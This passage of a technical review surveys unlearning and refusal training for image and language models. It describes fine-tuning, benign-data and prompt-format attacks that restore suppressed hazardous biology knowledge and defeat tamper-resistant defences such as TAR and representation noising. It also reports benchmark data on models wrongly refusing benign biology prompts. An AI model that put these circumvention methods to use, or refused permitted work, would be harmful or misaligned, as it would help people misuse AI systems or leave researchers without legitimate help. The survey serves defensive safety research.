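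Li and colleagues compared ResAlign with IMMA and with the method in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024), which tries to make related benign abilities break down if someone fine-tunes the model on the harmful concept. After fine-tuning on the two benign collections, models produced sexual images for 7.5% and 13.2% of prompts with IMMA, 11.3% and 15.2% with Meta-Unlearning, and 1.9% and 6.9% with ResAlign. The comparison gives ResAlign an advantage, because IMMA was built to stop deliberate attacks and Li and colleagues had to adapt it to this task. It also shows that a defence against one kind of fine-tuning, malicious or benign, needs a separate test against the other.

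### Maximising the relearning delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure how slowly a model relearns and then design a method to increase that number. Let E(t) be the model's error on the forget set after t steps of relearning, and E* the error of a model fully trained on that set. Over K steps, the relearning delay is

D = Σₜ [E(t) − E*], for t = 0 to K

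The delay is 6 if the excess error goes from 3 to 2, 1 and 0, but 4 if it goes from 3 to 1, 0 and 0. Unlike a recovery budget, this score uses the whole course of relearning and needs no threshold. But it also rises when the model starts with a larger error, so a high score doesn't always mean the model relearns slowly.

One method trains on the retain set, raises the error on the forget set, and mixes a little random noise into the weights at every step. The noise is meant to make the weights more like those of an untrained network. In such a network, the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows plain gradient descent.

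On image classifiers, the method combined long delays in relearning with good accuracy on the data it was supposed to keep. On Stable Diffusion, it shortened the delay in relearning harmful content. Adding the full method to ESD reduced the share of nude pictures from 41% to 33%, but the delay fell from 538 to 517. Adding it to SalUn reduced the share from 50% to 25%, and the delay fell from 530 to 507. The models therefore looked safer on release but relearned the harmful content about 4% faster by this measure. Their pictures of unrelated things improved.

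Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam, the optimiser they used for relearning on Stable Diffusion, because their theory assumes plain gradient descent. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which can compensate for the uneven steepness that the noise is supposed to create. Even under plain gradient descent, their theory wouldn't guarantee slow relearning, because the method is designed to raise an upper bound on the delay, and the actual delay may not rise with it. A guarantee would require a lower bound that covers the optimisers an attacker might choose.

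## How is a capability suppressed in a trained language model, and what else is lost?

Developers can train a language model to refuse certain requests, or use unlearning to make it worse at producing the answers. Unlearning methods either lower the probability of those answers or disrupt the internal activity that produces them. Most also include a second training objective that limits the damage to the model's other capabilities.

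### Training a model to refuse

A common method of safety fine-tuning is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training minimises

−(1/β) · log σ( β · log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β · log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives response y to prompt x, and π₀ is the same probability in the original model. The preferred response is y₊ and the rejected one is y₋. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss reacts to changes in π. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

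Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, built preference pairs for hazardous biology and cybersecurity. GPT-4 wrote questions based on the documents in a forget set. For these questions, the preferred response was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected response was the correct answer. For questions based on the retain set, the preference was reversed. The model therefore learns which questions to refuse from the contrast between the two sets. The loss doesn't require the model to forget the hazardous answers, because making refusals to those questions more likely is enough to reduce it.

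### Gradient ascent and its bounded successor

Ordinary training lowers the model's loss on its examples. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimising the average of log π(y|x) over that set. This average has no lower limit, so the training has no natural stopping point. For a single answer, log π(y|x) is −4.6 at a probability of 1% and −9.2 at 0.01%, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero.

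Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, attribute the resulting damage to the size of the updates. They show that in a simple classifier, the gradient stays about as large after the model stops giving the answer as it was before. The weights therefore keep changing at a steady rate, and a language model trained this way soon produces gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

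Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is DPO without the preferred response. With r = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x), the loss for each example is

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

which cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

At the start, r and w are both 1, so gradient ascent and NPO make the same update. With β = 1, w falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely, so NPO makes almost no further updates on answers it has already suppressed. With a smaller β, w falls more slowly. At β = 0.1, it is still 0.77 when the answer is a hundredth as likely. In the simple classifier, the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

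Zhang and colleagues tested both on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Researchers train a model on all the authors, make it unlearn some of them, and compare the result with a model that was never trained on those authors. When the target was 1% of the authors, forgetting under gradient ascent was best at the sixth step and then deteriorated drastically. When the target was 10%, only NPO combined with training on the retain set produced a model that came close to the comparison model and kept most of its other abilities. Models trained with DPO, or trained directly to answer "I don't know", often gave that answer to commonsense questions too.

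Training on the retain set also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. But facts about invented authors are easy to remove because little else the model knows depends on them, whereas dangerous virology overlaps far more with related subjects.

### Redirecting internal activity

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on a layer inside the network. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

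E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

E_forget and E_retain are averages over the two sets. The vector h(x) is the layer's average activity while the model processes text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activity on the same text. The unit vector u has a random direction that stays fixed throughout training. The activity moves along u by a distance set by c, and α weighs the second term against the first. The first term pushes the activity on every hazardous text toward the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the activity on other text close to the original model's.

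The later layers then have little information about the question. Dang and colleagues argue that this makes the model unsure of the next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that the first term fails to converge when the original activity is longer than c, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, adjusts c to the length of the activity.

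An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* used a method called CUT, which compared the model's activity on the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by the same hazardous subject. CUT then moved the activity on hazardous text along the difference. The Zephyr-7B scores given earlier come from CUT. RMU replaced the novice-expert difference with a random direction and achieves nearly the same result.

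Circuit breaking, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, does away with a fixed destination. On harmful text, it minimises

ReLU( h(x)·h₀(x) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h₀(x)‖) )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the new and the original activity. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so this term of the loss stops falling once the two are at right angles. If the original activity were (3, 1), RMU with c·u = (6, 8) would pull it towards (6, 8), whereas the circuit-breaking term would be zero at (−1, 3) or any other vector at right angles to (3, 1). A second term keeps the activity on the retain set close to the original. Its weight rises from zero at the start of training to equal the first term's weight at the end.

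Zou and colleagues often delete the user's request from the harmful examples and keep only the harmful response. If the request were kept, a model that already refuses such requests would show the internal activity of refusing. Deleting it aims the training at the process of writing harmful text, whatever the request was.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had refusal training, circuit breaking cut the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 12.4% to 1.2% when no attack was used. The average rate across these plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The attacks ranged from rewritten prompts to interference with the model's internal activity, but none changed the weights. The average score on a set of general tests fell only from 68.8 to 68.3, but those tests do not focus on topics closely related to the harmful ones.

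### What unlearning costs

Łucki and colleagues compared RMU, NPO and refusal training on Zephyr-7B. They took the most probable option as the model's answer even if the model would have refused. These are the scores, in per cent:

| Training | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| Refusal training with DPO | 27.9 | 49.7 |

The WMDP-Bio scores after training are close enough that the MMLU column gives a reasonable comparison of how much general knowledge was lost with each method. RMU lowered the MMLU score by 1 point, NPO by 6 and refusal training by more than 8. The large loss from refusal training is surprising, since it only needs to change whether the model answers. But Łucki and colleagues trained the NPO and DPO models themselves and used a version of RMU released by its designers, so better tuning may explain part of RMU's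 advantage.

RMU's single lost point doesn't show what happened to neighbouring subjects. CUT had a similarly small loss on MMLU overall but a steep one in virology, and the choice of retain set helps to explain why. *The WMDP Benchmark* collected harmless biology texts to use as the retain set, but trained on general Wikipedia articles instead. CUT worked better when the retain set differed clearly from the forget set, because similar texts could teach the model the hazardous material again. The texts best suited to protecting virology were therefore also the most likely to undo the unlearning, and the training included nothing to preserve the model's knowledge of virology.

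More recent methods have improved average scores without solving this problem. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores on Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, but it too uses Wikipedia text as its retain set.

*RippleBench* (2025) measures how unlearning affects a model's accuracy on topics at increasing distances from the target. It starts from 584 topics in WMDP-Bio and adds progressively more distant ones, for a total of 352,961 questions. With one unlearning method, ELM, accuracy recovers smoothly as the questions get further from the target. Accuracy drops steeply at every distance with GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on a retain set, and with TAR, which is designed to resist fine-tuning. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also finds that performance drops most on the retained examples closest to the forget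 set, so its method trains on them more often. Similarly, in image models, erasing the concept of a cup does the most harm to images of wine glasses.

Some of the damage is harder to anticipate. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) searches for sensible questions that the original model answered well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answers are not in the forget set. The search covers questions both closely related to the forget set and far removed from it. According to *PreUnlearn* (2026), it revealed damage that fixed tests such as MMLU can miss.

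A model may also fail on a harmless question because of the text that precedes it. *RA$^2$* (2026) tests this by placing the same benign question after either a harmless cue or one close to a hazardous topic. In one example, an algebra problem follows a question about how historians tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. Methods like RMU could plausibly fail such a test, since Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as adding persistent noise once the model detects hazardous content. The model might then answer both the history question and the algebra problem with nonsense.

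### Refusals on both sides of the line

Refusals can fail in the same two directions, by letting hazardous requests through or by blocking benign ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a benchmark from SecureBio, measure both. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts in three tiers:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on the narrow set of topics with the highest risk, which models should refuse for general users.
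- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern has 149 prompts on research with notable potential for misuse, which verified scientists should be able to discuss.
- Related Biology has 144 prompts that models should always answer. Some concern ordinary laboratory techniques, and others ask for general or widely known information about risky subjects.

The refusal score combines the first two tiers, so a developer who chose to let the model answer every dual-use question would lose 37 of the 100 points, even if the model refused every question in the most dangerous tier.

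Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. If the company's filter blocked an attempt, it counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three other models voted on whether the response contained the specific substance requested. Warnings made no difference, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The table adds newer figures from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). All scores are percentages.

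| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | about 99 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November 2026 | about 99 | 56.7 |
| Grok 4.7, early October 2026 | 88.5 | 97–99 |
| Grok 4.7, early November 2026 | about 80 | 97–99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original study | 96.4 | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, original study | 47.1 | 98–100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, original study | 5.6 | 98–100 |

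Even after its improvement, Opus 5.5 declined about 62 of the 144 benign prompts (43%) in an average run. That rate does not carry over to ordinary biology questions, because 10 of the 24 benign themes are deliberately close to the boundary. In the original study, the wrongful refusals by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 clustered in those themes. However, biosafety officers and virology students work close to that boundary every day.

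These scores measure a whole service, and filters outside the model account for some of the largest changes. SecureBio attributes the recent shifts in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to blocks in the companies' interfaces. In the original study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score rose from 45.5% to 73.5% within weeks, while its score on benign prompts changed by at most about two points. Over the same period, such blocks went from producing none of its refusals to producing nearly all of them. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that greater safety need not reduce usefulness. The result is good evidence of that for filters, but it provides little evidence about what training can achieve inside the weights.

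That difference matters most for open-weight models, and the best one in the study, gpt-oss-120b, refused fewer than half of the hazardous prompts.

### Avoiding damage instead of repairing it

Most unlearning methods damage the model and train on the retain set to repair it. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, argue that repair is inefficient, because pretraining has already brought the weights close to their best values at great expense. Their technique, disruption masking, blocks harmful updates before they happen. For each weight, let g_u be the gradient of the unlearning loss and g_r the gradient of the retain loss. The update uses

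g = g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and g = 0 otherwise

Training moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient. Here, g_u is the gradient of the unlearning loss and g_r is the gradient of the loss on retained text. If g_u is 0.4 and g_r is 0.1, lowering the weight reduces both losses, so the method updates the weight. If g_u is −0.3 and g_r is 0.2, unlearning would raise the weight and increase the loss on retained text, so the method leaves the weight unchanged. The method uses a running average of g_r because a single batch of text might miss something important.

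Masking protects retained performance only for small steps, and only as far as the retain set represents what people want to keep. Sondej and colleagues tested models with up to a billion weights, allowed a drop of at most one point on MMLU, and left out all questions on biology and health. Their results show that masking protects general knowledge while the model unlearns hazardous biology, but not whether it also protects harmless knowledge of biology and health.

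The comparison with ordinary unlearning may also overstate the method's advantage. In the comments on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on this work, one commenter objected that the conventional run in one plot had damaged the model so badly that better settings would surely have helped. The reply conceded that slower unlearning would have let the repair keep up better, though not perfectly, and would have made training much longer.

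A later paper shows why damage occurs despite the mask. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the update that makes a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The same update suppressed "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

The structure of a weight update explains the overlap. For one token, the update to a layer is the product of the activity a that enters the layer and the gradient g that comes back to it. The similarity between the updates for two facts is then

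cos(a₁, a₂) · cos(g₁, g₂)

If the two facts had cosines of 0.95 and 0.88, their updates would overlap by 84%. Most of what the network represents at that moment concerns capitals, countries and English grammar, and very little is specific to France. Sondej and colleagues' mask filters the update using the gradient from other retained text, which never exactly matches the damage to Madrid.

CIR therefore removes the shared part first. It finds the directions that recur most across the training texts, subtracts them from both a and g, and computes the update from what remains. If this reduced each cosine to 0.3, the overlap would fall to 9%. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. When they held two older methods to the same limit, neither lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than about one point. They also report that the unlearning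 reversed by later fine-tuning is usually the part done beyond this limit, so in their experiments the more selective unlearning was also more durable.

But CIR treats common directions as irrelevant. It usually computes them on the forget set itself, so knowledge shared by all the hazardous texts might survive along with the grammar. The loss on Wikipedia text again measures general ability rather than knowledge close to the removed capability.

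### How much change is damage?

All of these methods count any departure from the original model on retained text as harm. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) question this in *Not All Change Is Damage* for models that people will fine-tune after release. Some defences simulate this fine-tuning and penalise the model if it changes the model's answers on retained text. But useful learning changes those answers too, so a model could avoid the penalty by becoming unable to learn anything.

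Their method, update-matched unlearning, starts with a model that has already undergone unlearning. It makes two copies, trains one further as the defended model and keeps the other as a reference. It then records a simulated round of fine-tuning and applies the same change in the weights, Δ, to both copies. Let q₀ be the reference's predictions on retained text before this change, q_Δ its predictions afterwards, and p_Δ the defended model's predictions afterwards. The usual penalty and the new one are

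KL(q₀ ‖ p_Δ) and KL(q_Δ ‖ p_Δ)

where KL measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. Suppose the reference gave a correct answer a probability of 0.60 before fine-tuning and 0.80 after it, and the defended model now gives it 0.78. The usual penalty pulls the defended model back towards 0.60, while the new one pulls it up towards 0.80. Another part of the loss still suppresses the target.

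In one experiment, Li and colleagues used gradient ascent with retain training to remove facts about invented authors, then fine-tuned the model to classify news. It reached 82.0% accuracy, against 86.7% for a model without unlearning. Adding a defence with the usual penalty lowered accuracy to 78.9%, while the update-matched version raised it to 85.2%. Both defences made the removed facts harder to recover.

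The method also reduced damage to retained facts. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on those facts after it unlearned facts about real people. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 89.2%.

| Unlearning method | Alone | With update matching |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| RMU | 77.8 | 87.5 |
| NPO | 56.3 | 61.4 |

The gain for NPO is modest, and the questions come from the retain set, which the training also uses. Accuracy on the forgotten facts was exactly zero in every case. The test was multiple-choice, so a model that had lost the facts should sometimes guess correctly. A score of zero suggests the model had learned to avoid the right answer or no longer chose an option.

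Update matching accounts better for damage from later training, but its reference is still a model that has already undergone unlearning. If the first round of unlearning removed some harmless virology knowledge, the reference may lack it too.

### When the target and its neighbour share facts

France and Spain have different capitals, so a better method could in principle make the model forget one and keep the other. The two facts overlap in how the model represents them. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* suggests that the model mostly forgets how to understand the English word "capital" in this context, since the forgetting barely carries over to languages with other alphabets. This kind of damage is avoidable, and methods such as CIR try to avoid it.

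Other damage would remain even with a perfect method, because harmful and legitimate work can depend on the same knowledge. Suppose a dangerous procedure depends on five facts and vaccine research uses four of them. Removing the fifth would block the procedure and leave the research intact, as long as the model could not infer that fact from the others. If vaccine research uses all five, removing any of them harms it, and the most selective option is to remove the one researchers need least.

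Some of this loss is intended. *The WMDP Benchmark* aims to keep general biology while removing expert knowledge that leads to bioweapons, such as methods for reconstructing viruses, so it accepts some loss in virology. Its developers did not try to unlearn hazardous chemistry, because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The definition in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* likewise excludes any question that the forget set could answer. If a vaccine researcher asks a harmless question whose answer is in the forget set, the loss of that answer counts as successful removal.

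Refusal training can be more selective, because a model can refuse a request for a procedure and still explain the underlying biology. But when a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same answer, the right response depends on who is asking. BioTIER's middle tier assumes that someone has checked who the user is, and *The WMDP Benchmark* similarly proposes giving the public an unlearned model and approved researchers the original. A company can do this on its own servers, but nobody checks who downloads open weights, so the researcher and the attacker get the same version.

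## How much fine-tuning undoes suppression in a language model, and can training make it resist?

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmful data has consistently undone ordinary unlearning and refusal training within dozens of steps. Some newer methods train the model to resist such fine-tuning. Their developers often report that the protection survives thousands of training examples or more, but in outside tests the best methods have lasted several hundred steps, usually with a serious loss of general knowledge and fluency.

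### Are the facts still in the weights?

As with image models, a capability that returns after targeted fine-tuning may have remained in the model all along or may be newly learned. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell which.

They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 instead, and every training text had given that year. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. With θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the correct answer, this means

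I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that the weights reveal about the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another. The year Juan Carlos became king of Spain, for example, doesn't help anyone guess the year Pac-Man came out.
2. They split the facts at random into two sets, T and V.
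3. They unlearn both sets.
4. They fine-tune the model on T alone and test it on V.

Training on T cannot teach the model the facts in V. If the model can state those facts again after this training, they were still in its weights, and the training only undid whatever had stopped the model from stating them.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama-3-8B with three methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from pretraining and covered historical dates, MMLU subjects, and hazardous biology and cybersecurity. T had 628 questions and V had 157. They measured the result as

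recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

When unlearning lowered accuracy on the retained questions by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%, which restores about four fifths of the original model's lead over guessing.

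Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU unlearning until accuracy on the retained questions dropped to 25%, but retraining still brought back the forgotten dates. The facts often returned even when the unlearning training included nothing to preserve other abilities. So the need to keep the model useful does not explain why these methods leave the information in place.

The results differed for facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented names and birth years, then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods. After RMU, most of the facts came back. After the other two methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to guessing. If the original model scored 90%, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 28%. An earlier version of the paper had reported that these facts came back too. A reviewer's question led Deeb and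 Roger to find that some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and correcting the data reversed the result.

They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make them easier to remove. They tested only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to be cautious about TOFU and other benchmarks that use invented facts.

Retraining a model on some facts and checking whether others return is a much better way to detect hidden knowledge than to prove its absence. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to imitate this by making a model hide some birthdays and keep others, while its earlier layers still held all of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, so the test can detect at least some selective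 hiding. It doesn't work for skills, because nobody can split a skill such as programming into two parts that reveal nothing about each other.

### Fine-tuning on harmless text

Fine-tuning may restore unlearned knowledge without using any of the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on public text that was loosely related to the target but did not contain the answers. Another model graded answers to hazardous questions from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.9 before unlearning, 1.7 after gradient ascent and 5.2 after the fine-tuning. With NPO as the unlearning method, the score fell to 1.0 and rose to 5.1 after the fine-tuning.

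An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests why fine-tuning can undo suppression. They trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn the lists. When they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", the model started to write "Mark" again, although the new lists never included that name. After 17 fine-tuning steps, the pair returned in every test if it had occurred seven times in the original lists, but it never returned if it had occurred only once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the association between them.

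Hu and colleagues chose text related to the target, so their tests don't quite match how an ordinary user adapts a model. In the experiment with names, gibberish brought the pair back in only 9% of tests. Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested unrelated fine-tuning more directly in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* and found that it almost completely restored performance after RMU and another method, LLMU.

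*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) concludes that a shared topic plays only a limited part in such recoveries and that shared sentence structure matters more. This is plausible for forget sets of questions and answers in one rigid format, since a model could learn to fail on that format and recover when trained on it again. Varying the format before unlearning consistently reduced recovery from fine-tuning on harmless data, made forgetting faster and did less harm to other abilities. This is a promising way to prevent accidental recovery, but someone who has text about the target itself can fine-tune on that text directly.

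### Eight methods under attack

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers attacked each model with prompts, interference with its internal activity, and fine-tuning limited to 16 steps and 128 examples. The table shows six of the methods, including two that are meant to resist fine-tuning, representation noising and TAR.

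| Method | WMDP-Bio, % | WMDP-Bio after strongest tampering, % | MMLU, % | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 25 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

Every suppression method that kept the model useful lost most of its effect after fine-tuning. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points. One step can hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so nearly all of that knowledge must have been in the model already.

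Che and colleagues also scored how selective each removal was before any attack:

score = (drop in WMDP-Bio − drop in general ability) / (0.70 − 0.25)

The denominator is how much better the original model does than guessing, so a perfect removal scores 1. General ability is a weighted average, with conversation counting for half. Circuit breaking scored 0.96, the best of the eight methods, but a short attack still undid most of the suppression. TAR scored (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or 0.09. It was the only method to withstand most of the fine-tuning, but the model often struggled to write fluent sentences, so Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable.

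On 64 of the 65 models tested, which included several versions from each method, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt. Fine-tuning is therefore useful even to developers who keep their weights private, because it can give a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might extract.

### Simulating the attack during training

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It first applies an ordinary unlearning method similar to RMU. It then trains the model in two nested loops, like those that IMMA uses for image models. The inner loop fine-tunes the current weights on the target for 64 steps. The outer loop checks how well the attacked model now predicts hazardous text and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will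 achieve less. Over 750 rounds, the outer loop minimises

a · E[L(A(θ))] + b · R(θ)

θ stands for the weights to be released and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. E is the average over different attacks, and L is low when the attacked model is bad at the target. R is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text stays close to what it was. a and b set how much each term counts.

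Like ResAlign, TAR needs an estimate of how a change in θ would affect A(θ). It writes A(θ) as θ + Δ and treats Δ, the change made by the attack, as fixed, so any change in θ changes A(θ) by the same amount. ResAlign's estimate accounts for how little of the change survives where the loss is steep. TAR's shortcut saves a lot of computation, but the outer loop may make changes that real fine-tuning would largely reverse.

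The results depended heavily on the choice of L. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, it learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss was low again by the later steps. Maximising entropy, which means spreading the attacked model's predictions as evenly as possible across all next tokens, worked better and eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

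Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the biology version against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The average WMDP-Bio score after an attack was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the unprotected model. But accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects had fallen from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. The average loss across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions was 10.6 points. They acknowledge this loss and report that resistance to fine-tuning with low-rank adapters was uneven.

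TAR helped less with refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, against 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

### Noise and the loss surface

Representation noising pushes the model's internal activity on harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer, which should leave little for an attacker's fine-tuning to build on. It does this without simulating an attack. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that the method withstood fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples in its main tests. The paper's appendix also describes a stronger attack that defeated the method and reports that the results depend heavily on the random seed.

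Other methods try to change the loss surface, which describes how the model's error varies with its weights. Fine-tuning moves downhill on this surface, so a developer can try to release the model at a point from which the way down is slow or does damage. SEAM, which Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tries to make harmful training ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on benign ones. A small attacking step of size η changes the benign loss by about

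−η (g_h · g_b)

SEAM trains the gradients of the harmful and benign losses to point in opposite directions, so their dot product is negative and a step of harmful fine-tuning raises the benign loss. With a product of −2 and a step size of 0.1, the benign loss rises by 0.2. The attacker would then get a model that complies with harmful requests but becomes less capable as fine-tuning continues. This calculation holds only near the released weights, and the gradients may line up differently after many steps.

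*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) emphasises plateaus, nearly flat regions of the loss surface where gradients are small and training makes little progress. Earlier work concentrated on the condition number, the ratio of the surface's largest curvature to its smallest. The paper compares its method, BECON, with representation noising under two fine-tuning attacks, each run with three random seeds. Lower scores mean less harmful output.

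| Attack and method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, representation noising | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| Attack A, BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Attack B, representation noising | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Attack B, BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

With only the first seed, representation noising looks much better than BECON. Averaged over three seeds, BECON is better against attack A and about equal against attack B. An attacker who can try several seeds will keep the most harmful result, and BECON is clearly better against both attacks when compared on that result. The comparison covers only three seeds and two attacks, chosen because representation noising had come out ahead on them. The paper's main results for open weights use a single seed.

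### Repeating the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had already shown how much such details matter. Qi and colleagues retested the released TAR and representation-noising models, at first with the developers' own code and settings. They shuffled the fine-tuning data, which the original code always presented in the same order, and ran each attack five times.

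A later study repeated three 1,000-step attacks on TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of them failed completely and the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the new runs, scores varied widely, but the highest score for each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. The study also attacked representation noising, and the most successful runs at two of the three learning rates made the model about as harmful as one with no defence.

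Average results can be misleading because an attacker needs only one success and can afford to try many times. If a single run has a one in five chance of success, ten runs have an 89% chance of at least one. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps and reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one kind of fine-tuning on the same data. The current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

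Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs, the gradients were very large at the start and the loss rose sharply, probably because the first updates badly damaged the model. When they used a version of the attack that avoided this instability, the loss fell smoothly and the knowledge came back consistently. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen entropy to prevent this kind of protection, which works only in the first few steps, but it seems they did not fully succeed.

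Harmless data also undid both defences. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples restored much of the harmful behaviour that representation noising was meant to remove. Fine-tuning the TAR model on its own retain set of harmless biology text restored most of its WMDP-Bio score. That text is close to the target and might teach the model a few answers, but surely not most of them. Qi and colleagues conclude that the information was probably still in both models.

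Changing the prompt format, without any fine-tuning, was enough to recover suppressed knowledge from the first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released. The model scored near chance on WMDP-Bio in the usual format but above 45% in another. They fixed this in the second version, but it became oversensitive to benign biology questions. It also did notably worse when tested on a wider range of tasks than the original paper had covered, and it answered some harmful requests that the unmodified model would have refused.

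### TamperBench

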